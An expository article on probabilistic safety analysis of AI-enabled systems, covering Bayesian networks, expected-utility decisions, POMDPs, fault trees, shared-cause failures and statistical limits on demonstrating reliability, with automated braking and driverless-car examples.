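# Probabilistic models and decision-theoretic agents in the safety analysis of AI systems

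## What do probability and models of agents offer to safety analysis?

Safety analysis is the part of engineering that studies how a system could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and how well the evidence supports these conclusions. Engineers developed its methods for railways, aircraft and power stations, whose designers could write down what each part had to do. Many newer systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and some of these systems choose their own actions from moment to moment. To analyse them, engineers have borrowed from probability theory and decision theory. Probability theory, especially its Bayesian branch, provides rules for revising a degree of belief when evidence comes in. Decision theory describes how an agent, a system that chooses actions based on what it observes, should choose when the results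 are uncertain.

### Hazard, risk and failure

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and published its safety documentation in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When SMIRK's radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image at that spot for a pedestrian. A further check rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the image passes this check, the car brakes with full force.

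A hazard is a system state that leads to harm in some circumstances. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. The car may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for something else, such as an animal or a traffic cone, which they call ghost braking. They rated the missed pedestrian as more severe, but a driver can still brake after a miss, while nobody has time to counteract a sudden full stop. A network tuned to report people more readily will miss fewer pedestrians but brake for other things more often.

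*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a failure as a departure from specified or expected behaviour, and a fault as the cause of a failure. It adds that many of the worst recent accidents involved components that worked as required but interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. The car industry accordingly has separate standards for hazards caused by malfunctions (ISO 26262) and hazards caused by functions that work as intended but not well enough (ISO 21448). For example, ISO 21448 covers a working camera that cannot detect a person in fog.

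Fog may also lie outside the car's operational design domain, the term standards use for the range of situations a car is designed to handle. SMIRK's domain is narrow, covering only simulated country roads in rural areas. A claim that a system is safe holds only within its domain, so the system needs a way to detect when it has left that domain, which is difficult. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a car which uses its camera to check for fog relies on the same error-prone kind of component for that check.

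Safety analysis deals with two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world, such as whether a child will step out from behind a van in the next second. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how often the network fails to detect people in raincoats. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. But the boundary between the two can move, because a better sensor may measure what the old one left to chance, so the National Academies advise engineers to trace the sources of aleatory uncertainty.

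### What a learned component changes

Classical verification compares an implementation with its specification, but a learned component has little specification to compare with. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, which images contain a pedestrian, and the National Academies conclude that the training examples themselves are the specification. This specification is always incomplete, because no data set covers every possible input. Safety then depends on a smoothness assumption, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs.

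Engineers can still set targets, but they have to state them as rates. SMIRK's network must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%, miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres, and produce false reports in at most 0.1% of images. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. Requirements like these already call for probability, because no single image can show whether the network meets them.

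An overall rate can hide large differences between conditions. In crash statistics from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%, yet the effect is negligible on dark roads. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a track experiment in which researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy and varied its clothing and the street lighting. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run. A Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. When the dummy wore white, the Honda did not slow on an unlit road, cut its speed by 95% under modest lighting, and cut it by only 62% when the researchers doubled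 the light. Three models are too few to describe the market, but the results show that a failure rate means little unless it is reported with the pedestrian's clothing and the lighting.

Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones, and a network may learn to rely on an accidental cue. One classifier meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The wider problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can arise because the training data had gaps or came from a simulator, or because situations that used to be rare have become common.

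### Bayes' rule and Bayesian networks

Bayes' rule states how a probability should change in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) reads "the probability of H given E". P(H) is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability after it.

To apply the rule to the car with invented figures, suppose that one in five of the objects the radar reports is a pedestrian. Suppose also that by day the network recognises 93% of pedestrians and mistakes 2% of other objects for people. If the network reports a pedestrian, the posterior probability that one is there is 0.93 × 0.2 / (0.93 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8), or 92%. If it reports no pedestrian, the probability falls to 1.8%. If the network recognises only half of all pedestrians at night, the probability that one is there when it reports none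 is 11%, about six times the daytime figure.

Real systems involve many uncertain quantities at once, and a full table of their joint probabilities soon gets out of hand: n yes-or-no quantities need 2ⁿ − 1 separate numbers. A Bayesian network is a more compact way of writing the table. It is a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is an uncertain quantity and carries a table of probabilities conditional on its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. The joint probability is the product of the entries from these tables:

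P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Kochenderfer (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a failing satellite with five yes-or-no quantities, which needs 10 numbers in this form instead of 31. The car works in much the same way. Let D stand for darkness, W for a person walking in the car's path, R for a radar detection, C for recognition by the camera's network and B for braking. Then

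P(D, W, R, C, B) = P(D) × P(W) × P(R | W) × P(C | D, W) × P(B | R, C)

and 12 numbers are enough. Keep the recognition rates above, and add that a quarter of driving is in the dark, that the radar detects 98% of pedestrians, and that the car brakes only when R and C are both true. The product rule then gives a 19% chance that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian.

The same network also supports reasoning from effect to cause. Given a missed pedestrian, the probability that it was dark rises from 25% to 66%, and the probability that the radar failed is about 10%. If we then learn that it was dark, the probability of radar failure drops to 4%, because darkness already accounts for the miss. This pattern, known as "explaining away", is a large part of why these networks are useful for diagnosis.

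The network needs fewer numbers because it leaves out arrows, and each missing arrow is an independence assumption. The car's network has no arrow from darkness to the radar and no node for rain, which might degrade both sensors together. Kochenderfer warns that the network may misrepresent the joint distribution if its independence assumptions are wrong. The error can be large. Suppose the camera's network misses 7% of pedestrians in a single image, and an analyst treats five successive images as independent. The chance of missing someone in all five is then 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million. But a pedestrian in a reflective jacket is wearing it in all five images. If such clothing causes the misses, the true figure is closer to the share of pedestrians who wear it.

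Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) did much to establish Bayesian networks in artificial intelligence. Pearl was concerned with how a machine could reason from uncertain evidence. Safety engineers later adopted the method to analyze machines.

### Agents and their decisions

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995; fourth edition 2020) did much to popularize the view of an AI system as a rational agent. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. An ideal rational agent takes the action with the best expected result by some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows. Because this standard concerns expected results, an agent may choose well and still cause an accident, just as a person may sensibly cross an empty street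 and be killed by a door that has fallen off an airliner. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, based on the current state or the history of its observations.

Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how good they are. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a, evidence) × U(outcome)

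Suppose that for the car, hitting a pedestrian has a utility of −1000, a needless emergency stop −50, and everything else 0, and that braking always prevents the collision. If p is the probability that a pedestrian is there, driving on has an expected utility of −1000p and braking has one of −50(1 − p), so braking is better when p exceeds about 4.8%. In the earlier example, the camera's network detected no pedestrian, and p was 1.8% by day and 11% at night. The car should therefore drive on by day and brake at night, even though the camera output is the same.

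An influence diagram represents a problem like this one as a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and utility. Decision analysts including Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams in the mid-1970s. In the car's diagram, arrows run from the radar and the camera to the braking decision, because their outputs are available when the car acts. No arrow runs from the pedestrian to that decision, because the car can only infer whether a pedestrian is present. Arrows run from both the pedestrian and the decision to the utility node.

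The diagram can also be used to calculate the value of information. Without a camera, the car would brake for every object the radar reports, because the 20% prior is well above the threshold, and the expected utility would be −40. The daytime camera raises the expected utility to −14.8. At night it stays at −40, because the car brakes whatever the camera's network outputs, so on these numbers the camera adds no value after dark.

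Braking usually involves a sequence of decisions, which a Markov decision process (MDP) can model. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a. An MDP used to choose a policy also has a reward for each step and usually a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the braking example, the state might include the car's speed and the pedestrian's position and velocity, and the actions would be degrees of braking. If the pedestrian's next step also depends on whether they made eye contact with the driver a second ago, the state must include that too, or the assumption fails.

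A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives only imperfect signals of the state. It adds a set of observations and the probability O(o | s′, a) of each observation o. The agent keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over states, and updates it after every action and observation:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

At every step, the sum gives a prediction of where things will have moved, and the factor in front applies Bayes' rule to correct that prediction with the latest sensor readings.

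Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, built a planner on this principle for a car passing parked vehicles that may hide a pedestrian. They divided the car's speed and lane position, and the pedestrian's position, speed and direction, into about 1.5 million discrete states. The planner may accelerate gently, hold its speed or brake at up to 4 m/s². It incurs penalties for collisions, for driving below the desired speed and for intervening too often. While the sensors detect nobody behind the obstacle, the planner's belief about the pedestrian's position stays spread evenly over the hidden positions, which is enough to make the car slow down.

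The problem is too large to solve exactly, so Schratter and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the state becomes fully visible after one step. A policy computed this way does not account for the value of gathering information, whereas the National Academies recommend that a car unsure of an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach partly to see it better. Schratter and colleagues also kept a separate emergency brake, which overrides the planner when milder measures can no longer prevent a collision. In simulation, the planner could avoid every collision with or without the emergency brake, but its average speed was higher with the brake.

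### The analyst's model and the system's model

The planner that slows down beside parked cars contains a probabilistic model, which it uses five times a second. SMIRK combines a neural network with fixed thresholds and has no such model; the probabilities in its safety documentation come from the people who analysed it. People probably confuse these two uses of probability because they involve the same mathematics and often the same vocabulary. An error in the system's model changes what the car does on the road, whereas an error in the analyst's model changes only what people believe about the car.

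Schratter and colleagues show that the system's model can directly affect behaviour. Their planner uses an assumed probability that a pedestrian will appear from behind an obstacle. Raising that probability, without changing the simulated pedestrians, lowered the car's average speed and the number of emergency stops, and markedly affected collisions.

Their tests also show why the two models should differ. The planner's model contains no pedestrian faster than 7.2 km/h, but the test scenarios, which came from the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP, include one who crosses at 8 km/h. The tests still produced no collisions. If the mismatch had caused a problem, only independent scenarios could have revealed it, because a simulator that copied the planner's assumptions would have included no pedestrian that fast.

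The confidence scores of a learned component raise the same issue. The network may give the output "pedestrian" a score of 0.99. That number is part of the system, and the analyst needs data about the world to find out whether pedestrians are present in 99% of such cases. If the frequencies match the scores, the component is well calibrated. The National Academies want every learned component to be well calibrated, and note that calibration data must resemble what the component will encounter in use. A planner that takes badly calibrated scores as inputs will compute a precise but mistaken belief.

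The word "agent" can lead to a similar mistake. Russell and Norvig treat the concept as "a tool for analyzing systems", and count even a clock as a very simple agent. The goals in such a description need not exist inside the system, and may only be the standard by which an outsider judges it. An analyst can therefore learn something by modeling SMIRK as an agent that trades missed pedestrians against ghost braking, even though no line of its code compares the two.

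### Four jobs for the models

Analysts use these models for four purposes, and a result that is good enough for one may be useless for another. One purpose is finding hazards, which depends mostly on the model's structure. To draw the car's network, an analyst has to ask how darkness, clothing and radar are related, much as an analyst using a fault tree, an older tool, traces an accident back to combinations of component failures. The analyst can do this before having any reliable probabilities, but the graph will still omit any cause that nobody thought of.

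To estimate the probability of a failure, analysts need data from tests, simulation or operation, and an argument that the data resemble the conditions of use. The result is an estimate, with some uncertainty, of how often the failure happens, such as how often a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian at night. If the failure is rare, most of the effort goes into producing enough examples to estimate its frequency.

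Verifying behaviour means showing that a stated property holds in every course of events the model allows, or holds with at least a stated probability. For the car, the property might be that it stops in time, with a probability of at least 0.999, whenever a pedestrian is more than 40 metres away. MDPs suit this job because they separate the system's choices from chance events in the world. The result is a theorem about the model, and it holds on the road only to the extent that the model's transition probabilities do. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers both estimation and verification. It starts with the search for failures and the estimation of their probability, then moves on to formal analysis of the states a system can reach and to monitoring while it runs.

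Justifying confidence in an estimate is a separate task from making it, because an estimate can be low but poorly founded. For example, a miss rate of one in ten thousand may come from a simulator that nobody has compared with a real street. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "assurance" for the work of showing that it is rational to believe such a figure. This work usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument with its supporting evidence. The safety case for SMIRK's one learned component, on simulated country roads, drew on 34 separate documents, data sets and test results.

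## How does a Bayesian network turn a hazard analysis into numbers?

A Bayesian network can assign a probability to a hazard only after someone has written that hazard down. A group of engineers therefore first lists the hazards, working from a diagram of the system. Most of the procedures for doing this are older than the learned components that engineers now apply them to.

### Naming the hazards

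In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each component in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and traces how each failure would affect the rest of the system. In the braking car, one entry might be a radar that returns no signal, so that the car never checks the camera image. FMEA suits hardware that fails in familiar ways, but it is weaker when every component works as designed and the accident comes from how they interact.

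Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and combines each node's attributes with guide words from a fixed list, which includes "no", "more", "less", "part of", "other than", "early" and "late". For the car's brake command, "no" produces the missed pedestrian, "late" produces braking that starts too close to the pedestrian, and "other than" might lead the team to ghost braking. The team then records the causes of each harmful deviation and what could be done about it. The fixed list makes the team consider deviations they would not have thought of unprompted.

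The HAZOP guide word "less" has a clear meaning for the flow in a pipe, but not for a neural network. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts the guide words in a study of an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object-detection network. The paper applies HAZOP separately to the whole vehicle, the process of building the learned component, and the layers inside that component. In the building process, "less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. The paper also adds "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data).

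At the level of the vehicle, Qi and colleagues applied "no action" to the link from camera to classifier and identified an erratic trajectory as a hazard, because the current pushes an idle vehicle off course. One of their remedies was acoustic guidance as a second source of information. In the building process, "wrong label" led them to identify low prediction accuracy, which they call a latent hazard because a mislabelled image harms nobody until the vehicle acts on what it learned from it. These entries are plausible, but we cannot tell from a single vehicle how many hazards a team using the new words would still miss. The choice of words is also subjective, and their rule for linking hazards across levels works only if the experts happen to pick the same word at each level.

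System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst draws the control loops, with their commands and feedback, and looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, given when it does harm, badly timed, or stopped too soon. Looking for commands that stop too soon can lead the analyst to a hazard in which a car releases the brake because a pedestrian, now very close, has dropped out of the camera's view. A list of component failures might not include this hazard, because no part has broken.

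According to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), earlier studies treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis, although the root of a learned component's error may lie in its data, training or architecture. The paper introduced an extension, DeepSTPA, and demonstrated it on an emergency-braking system trained by reinforcement learning. STPA is also fairly informal, and *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) points out that it has no mechanical check for inconsistencies or invalid assumptions. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues used language models for parts of the procedure and reported high accuracy on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built. The software probably saves time, but this accuracy does not show that it would find a hazard the engineers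 had overlooked.

### From fault tree to network

These procedures list hazards and their causes without probabilities. A fault tree uses logic gates to show how causes combine to produce one hazard, the top event. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs have failed, an OR gate if any of them has, and a "k out of n" gate if at least k of its n inputs have. If a car brakes only when radar and camera both report a pedestrian, "no braking" sits above an OR gate, because one missed detection is enough to cause it. If either report is enough to trigger the brakes, the gate is an AND.

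*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 1999) gives rules for translating a fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each basic event becomes a node without parents, and its table holds the probability that the component has failed. If the component fails at a constant rate λ, that probability at time t is 1 − e^(−λt). A component that appears in several branches of the tree gets only one node. Each gate becomes a node whose parents are its inputs and whose table contains only zeros and ones. For an AND gate, the probability of failure is 1 in the row where all inputs have failed and 0 in every other row. For an OR gate, it is 0 in the row where all inputs work and 1 in every other row. Portinale and Bobbio also worked through the example of a redundant multiprocessor in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems* (2001).

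An earlier example is an industrial controller with three parallel channels, a voter that follows the majority, and two power supplies. After 400,000 hours, the probability that the system has failed is 0.22. Its fault tree has 59 minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just sufficient to bring the system down. One is the failure of the voter alone, and the other 58 are pairs of failures.

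So far the network has only reproduced the tree's results, but it also makes it easy to reason backwards from a failure. If the controller has failed, the probability that any given processor is faulty rises from 0.175 to 0.384. A failure can also change the ranking of components. Beforehand, a channel's input unit is slightly more likely to be faulty than its output unit (0.106 against 0.093). After a system failure, the output unit is more likely to be faulty (0.204 against 0.172), because a processor that loses its own input can still read the other channels' inputs.

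The tables can also hold probabilities between zero and one. Portinale and Bobbio imagined a third power supply, shared with other machines and free 30% of the time. If both regular supplies fail, the controller now fails with probability 0.7 instead of 1, so the analyst changes one entry. Nodes can also have more than two states. A power supply might be working, dead or delivering too high a voltage, and in their example an over-voltage damages a processor two times out of three. An ordinary fault tree cannot represent that dependence because it assumes that the supply and processor fail independently.

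### Shared causes

Independence is a risky assumption when a design relies on redundancy. Take a car that brakes if either its camera or its radar reports a pedestrian, with invented figures. The probability of fog is 0.1. The camera misses a pedestrian with probability 0.2 in fog and 0.01 otherwise, and the radar with probability 0.1 in fog and 0.01 otherwise. In the network, arrows run from fog to both sensors, and

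P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00209

Averaged over all weather, the camera misses 2.9% of pedestrians and the radar 1.9%. An analyst who puts these two rates under an AND gate multiplies them and gets 0.00055 for the probability that both miss, about a quarter of the correct figure, 0.00209. The analyst can also use the network to work out the likely conditions after a double miss. Fog accounts for 0.002 of the 0.00209, so the probability that there was fog is about 96%, even though fog is present only a tenth of the time.

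Fog has a different effect on a car that brakes only when both sensors report. That car fails if either sensor misses, which happens 4.6% of the time, compared with 4.7% if the misses were independent. The total is slightly lower because fog makes the two sensors' misses coincide more often. Analysts therefore have most reason to look for shared causes underneath AND gates.

Fog is only one possible common cause of failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radar and lidar (a laser-based sensor), which may both fail to recognise a stationary object because their algorithms struggle to separate it from the background. Rain reduces the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long stopping distances. Sensors that work on different principles share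 fewer weaknesses, but they usually share some. Werling and colleagues therefore advise analysts to keep even a weak factor in the network if it affects several redundant channels.

A shared cause can also persist over time, as when a pedestrian wears the same reflective jacket in every image. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the same nodes at successive times and adds arrows from one time slice to the next. Under the Markov assumption, two slices are enough to specify the whole sequence. Suppose fog is either present in all five camera images or absent from all five, and the misses are otherwise independent. The camera then misses the pedestrian in all five with probability 0.1 × 0.2⁵ + 0.9 × 0.01⁵, or about 3.2 in 100,000. Raising the overall miss rate of 2.9% to the fifth power gives about 2 in 100 million, which is too low by a factor of more than 1,500.

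Dynamic networks can also handle failures whose order matters. *DBNet, a tool to convert Dynamic Fault Trees into Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Montani, Portinale and colleagues, 2005) automates the translation for fault trees that include such failures. One gate in these trees fails only if one component fails before another, for example when a protective device fails before the machine it protects. The translation adds a node that records the order. Another gate represents a spare that is less likely to fail while idle than while in use. The paper compares its results with those of other tools, which is a good check on the arithmetic but not on the failure rates that a user enters.

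### Where the tables come from

A node's probability table grows exponentially with its number of parents. A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ rows, so ten parents require 1,024 rows, or 59,049 if each parent has three states. Most of these rows describe combinations of conditions that nobody has tested or even seen.

A noisy-OR gate reduces the work by assuming that each cause acts separately. The analyst supplies the probability cᵢ that cause i alone would produce the effect, and a small "leak" probability l for causes missing from the model. The probability of the effect is then

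P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − l) × Π(1 − cᵢ)

where the product runs over the causes that are present. Ten causes now need 11 numbers. The formula cannot represent causes that make each other worse, however. If fog alone makes the camera miss 20% of pedestrians and darkness alone makes it miss 30%, a noisy-OR without a leak gives 44% for fog at night. If the combination blinds the camera almost completely, that figure is far too low. The leak is also a guess about whatever the analyst left out.

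Werling and colleagues ask experts to list the factors that might affect a sensor, run experiments on a test track to find which of them matter, and use recordings from a fleet of cars to find how often each condition occurs. The design of the experiments can determine which arrows end up in the graph. They illustrate this with simulated data on how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. When they varied one factor at a time over 100 runs, they found no significant effect from the angle of that vehicle. In the formula that generated the data, the angle matters only when the approaching car is driving fast, and it was driving slowly in all the runs that varied the angle. When they instead tried all 16 combinations of the four factors six times each, for a total of 96 runs, they detected the effect, and the confidence intervals were about a third narrower.

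The recommended estimate of a failure probability from counts is (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which follows from a prior under which every failure probability is equally likely. A component with no failures in 1,000 trials gets a failure probability of about one in a thousand instead of zero. In a table row with few trials, the prior dominates. With no failures in eight trials, for example, the estimate is one in ten. This is cautious, but a network with hundreds of such rows may produce a risk figure that mostly reflects the prior.

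Experts usually supply whatever the data cannot. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) prefer to have experts draw the graph and to estimate the probability tables from data, because expert judgements of probability are prone to bias. There seems to be little evidence on how large that bias is for learned components. An engineer who has maintained valves for twenty years has some basis for estimating how often they stick, but few people have as much experience with how often a particular neural network overlooks pedestrians in fog. Retraining the network may also make that experience obsolete. Analysts can test experts on similar questions with known answers and check how much the result depends on each estimate.

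The second check is called sensitivity analysis. Doubling one entry at a time gives the following results for the car that brakes on either report.

| Entry doubled | Probability that both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00209 |
| Fog (0.1 to 0.2) | 0.00408 |
| Camera misses in fog (0.2 to 0.4) | 0.00409 |
| Radar misses in fog (0.1 to 0.2) | 0.00409 |
| Camera misses in clear weather (0.01 to 0.02) | 0.00218 |
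| Radar misses in clear weather (0.01 to 0.02) | 0.00218 |

If an expert's estimate for clear weather is wrong by a factor of two, the answer changes by about 4%, whereas the same mistake in the estimate for fog nearly doubles it. The next round of tests should therefore take place in fog, even though nine-tenths of the car's driving will be in fog-free conditions.

### Networks for systems with learned components

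In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) built a Bayesian network for a self-parking car, starting from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian hidden by an object. They built a fault tree from this hazard and identified the conditions that affect each event, such as fog, lighting, road surface and speed. They then gave each condition measurable limits. Fog, for instance, has five bands, the densest with visibility below 60 metres. Experts normally set the initial probability tables, and data from simulation or operation can later correct them. The network is a proof of concept, so it demonstrates the procedure more than the accuracy of its figures.

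Gansch and colleagues compared a fault tree with a Bayesian network for the same system, which recognises objects with two sensors and fuses the results. In the network, small objects and dense traffic make occlusion more likely. Occlusion and object size affect the first sensor, and traffic density and distance affect the second. The fusion node nearly always misses an object when both sensors do, and almost never otherwise.

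One measure divides the current probability of a system failure by the probability that would remain without a given condition. For dense traffic, this ratio is infinite in the fault tree, because the tree's strict gates allow no failure in light traffic, but only 3.6 in the Bayesian network. An engineer who relied on the fault tree might conclude that keeping the car out of dense traffic would prevent the system failure entirely.

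An analyst can also use a Bayesian network to distinguish between observing a condition and changing it, an idea from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Suppose the analyst wants to know how much eliminating heavy and partial occlusion would help. Looking only at scenes without occlusion suggests that misses would fall by a factor of 2.5, but those scenes also tend to have larger objects and lighter traffic, which help the sensors anyway. To calculate the effect of the intervention itself, the analyst cuts the arrows leading into occlusion and leaves object size and traffic as they were, which gives a factor of 2.0.

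In a smaller example, the same confusion leads to a harmful safety measure. A camera misses 5.5% of objects overall, but the example's probabilities imply that it misses only 4.8% in bright light. Bright light usually means sunny weather, which is easier for the camera, but in any given weather the camera does best in medium light. When Gansch and colleagues added a step that brightens the images, the miss rate rose to 5.66%, while a step that shifts them towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39%. These differences are small, and all the probabilities in both examples are invented. The researchers leave validation on a real system to future work. Their calculations show that the choice between the two kinds of question can reverse a design decision, but not how often this happens in practice.

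In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) used a dynamic Bayesian network for an unmanned aircraft that steers along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Asaadi and colleagues wanted the probability that the aircraft stays within two metres of the line. They divided its true position into nine intervals and made each position depend on the previous position and on the neural network's two previous estimates. These three variables have nine, six and three states, so the probability table for position has 162 rows of nine probabilities each, far more than anyone would want to elicit from an expert.

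Asaadi and colleagues filled the table from runs in a flight simulator. They gave all nine intervals equal probability in each row to start with, so the probabilities stay equal for any combination the simulator never produced. A separate set of 280 decision trees turns each image into probabilities for the aircraft's position. Another node flags images unlike the training data, because they provide little information about where the aircraft is. The probability of staying within two metres is the sum of the probabilities for the seven middle intervals.

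The Bayesian network was tested on simulated taxi runs at constant speed. The samples used for its probability tables were different from those used to train the neural network, but both sets came from the same simulated airports, weather and times of day. This is a fair test of whether the Bayesian network describes the simulated aircraft, but both networks might still be wrong on a real runway with worn paint and standing water.

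In all these cases, the Bayesian network is the analyst's model, but some systems, including programs for medical diagnosis, are themselves Bayesian networks. In a doctoral thesis at the University of York, *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, Douthwaite (2018) found no published account of such a system in a directly safety-critical role. The thesis sets out objectives for checking the data, the model and the algorithms, and uses sensitivity analysis to decide where to focus. A variable must meet more objectives if it strongly influences the output and an error in it could have severe consequences. Douthwaite tried the approach on a medical case study built around ALARM, a well-known network for monitoring patients in intensive care.

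## How much safe operation shows that a system is reliable?

The probability tables in a Bayesian network need failure rates, and the most direct way to estimate a rate is to run the system and count its failures. This works well for common failures. For rare ones the count is often zero, and an engineer has to decide how much a long run without failures shows about the failure rate.

### Three divided by p

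Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial might be a mile of driving or one object for a camera to classify. Suppose also that the trials are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), so that no trial affects another and all have the same failure probability. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is 5% or less, a system with failure probability p would rarely have produced such a run. Statisticians then claim, with 95% confidence, that the true failure probability is below p. Solving for n gives

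n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 trials, an engineer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. If one failure occurs along the way, the figure for 95% confidence rises from 3 to 4.7, and with two failures it rises to 6.3.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applies the formula to driverless cars. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so about 4 million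 miles without a reported injury would show the same for the injury rate.

Real fleets will have some deaths, which increases the distance needed. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, for basing such calculations on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. By the normal approximation, one death in 243 million miles is just enough to show that a car is safer than human drivers, although a car with no deaths would need 275 million miles. An exact calculation puts the upper confidence limit on the first car's death rate at 1.8 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend the approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures.

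Aircraft engineers had met the same difficulty long before. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which makes 3/p three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of testing on a single system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli also rejected two apparent shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs, but reaching such low failure rates would still take far too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs side by side and multiply their failure probabilities. This assumes that the programs fail independently, and engineers would have to test the combination for about as long as a single program to check this.

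Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone with no initial view of the failure rate who sees a system run for a year without failing should give roughly even odds that it will run for another year without failing. An assessor who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after a test of a few thousand must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

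### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its taxis had driven more than 270 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of June, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over those miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 1,025 expected crashes for human drivers and about 185 actual crashes for Waymo. With 185 crashes, chance might shift the rate by about 15% either way, which is too little to explain the difference.

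The comparison with human drivers is a more likely source of error. People do not report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, whereas until 2025 companies with driverless cars had to report even a scraped undercarriage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers independent of Waymo judged which of 736 reported crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and only 22% qualified. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, very close to the company's own figure. They had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

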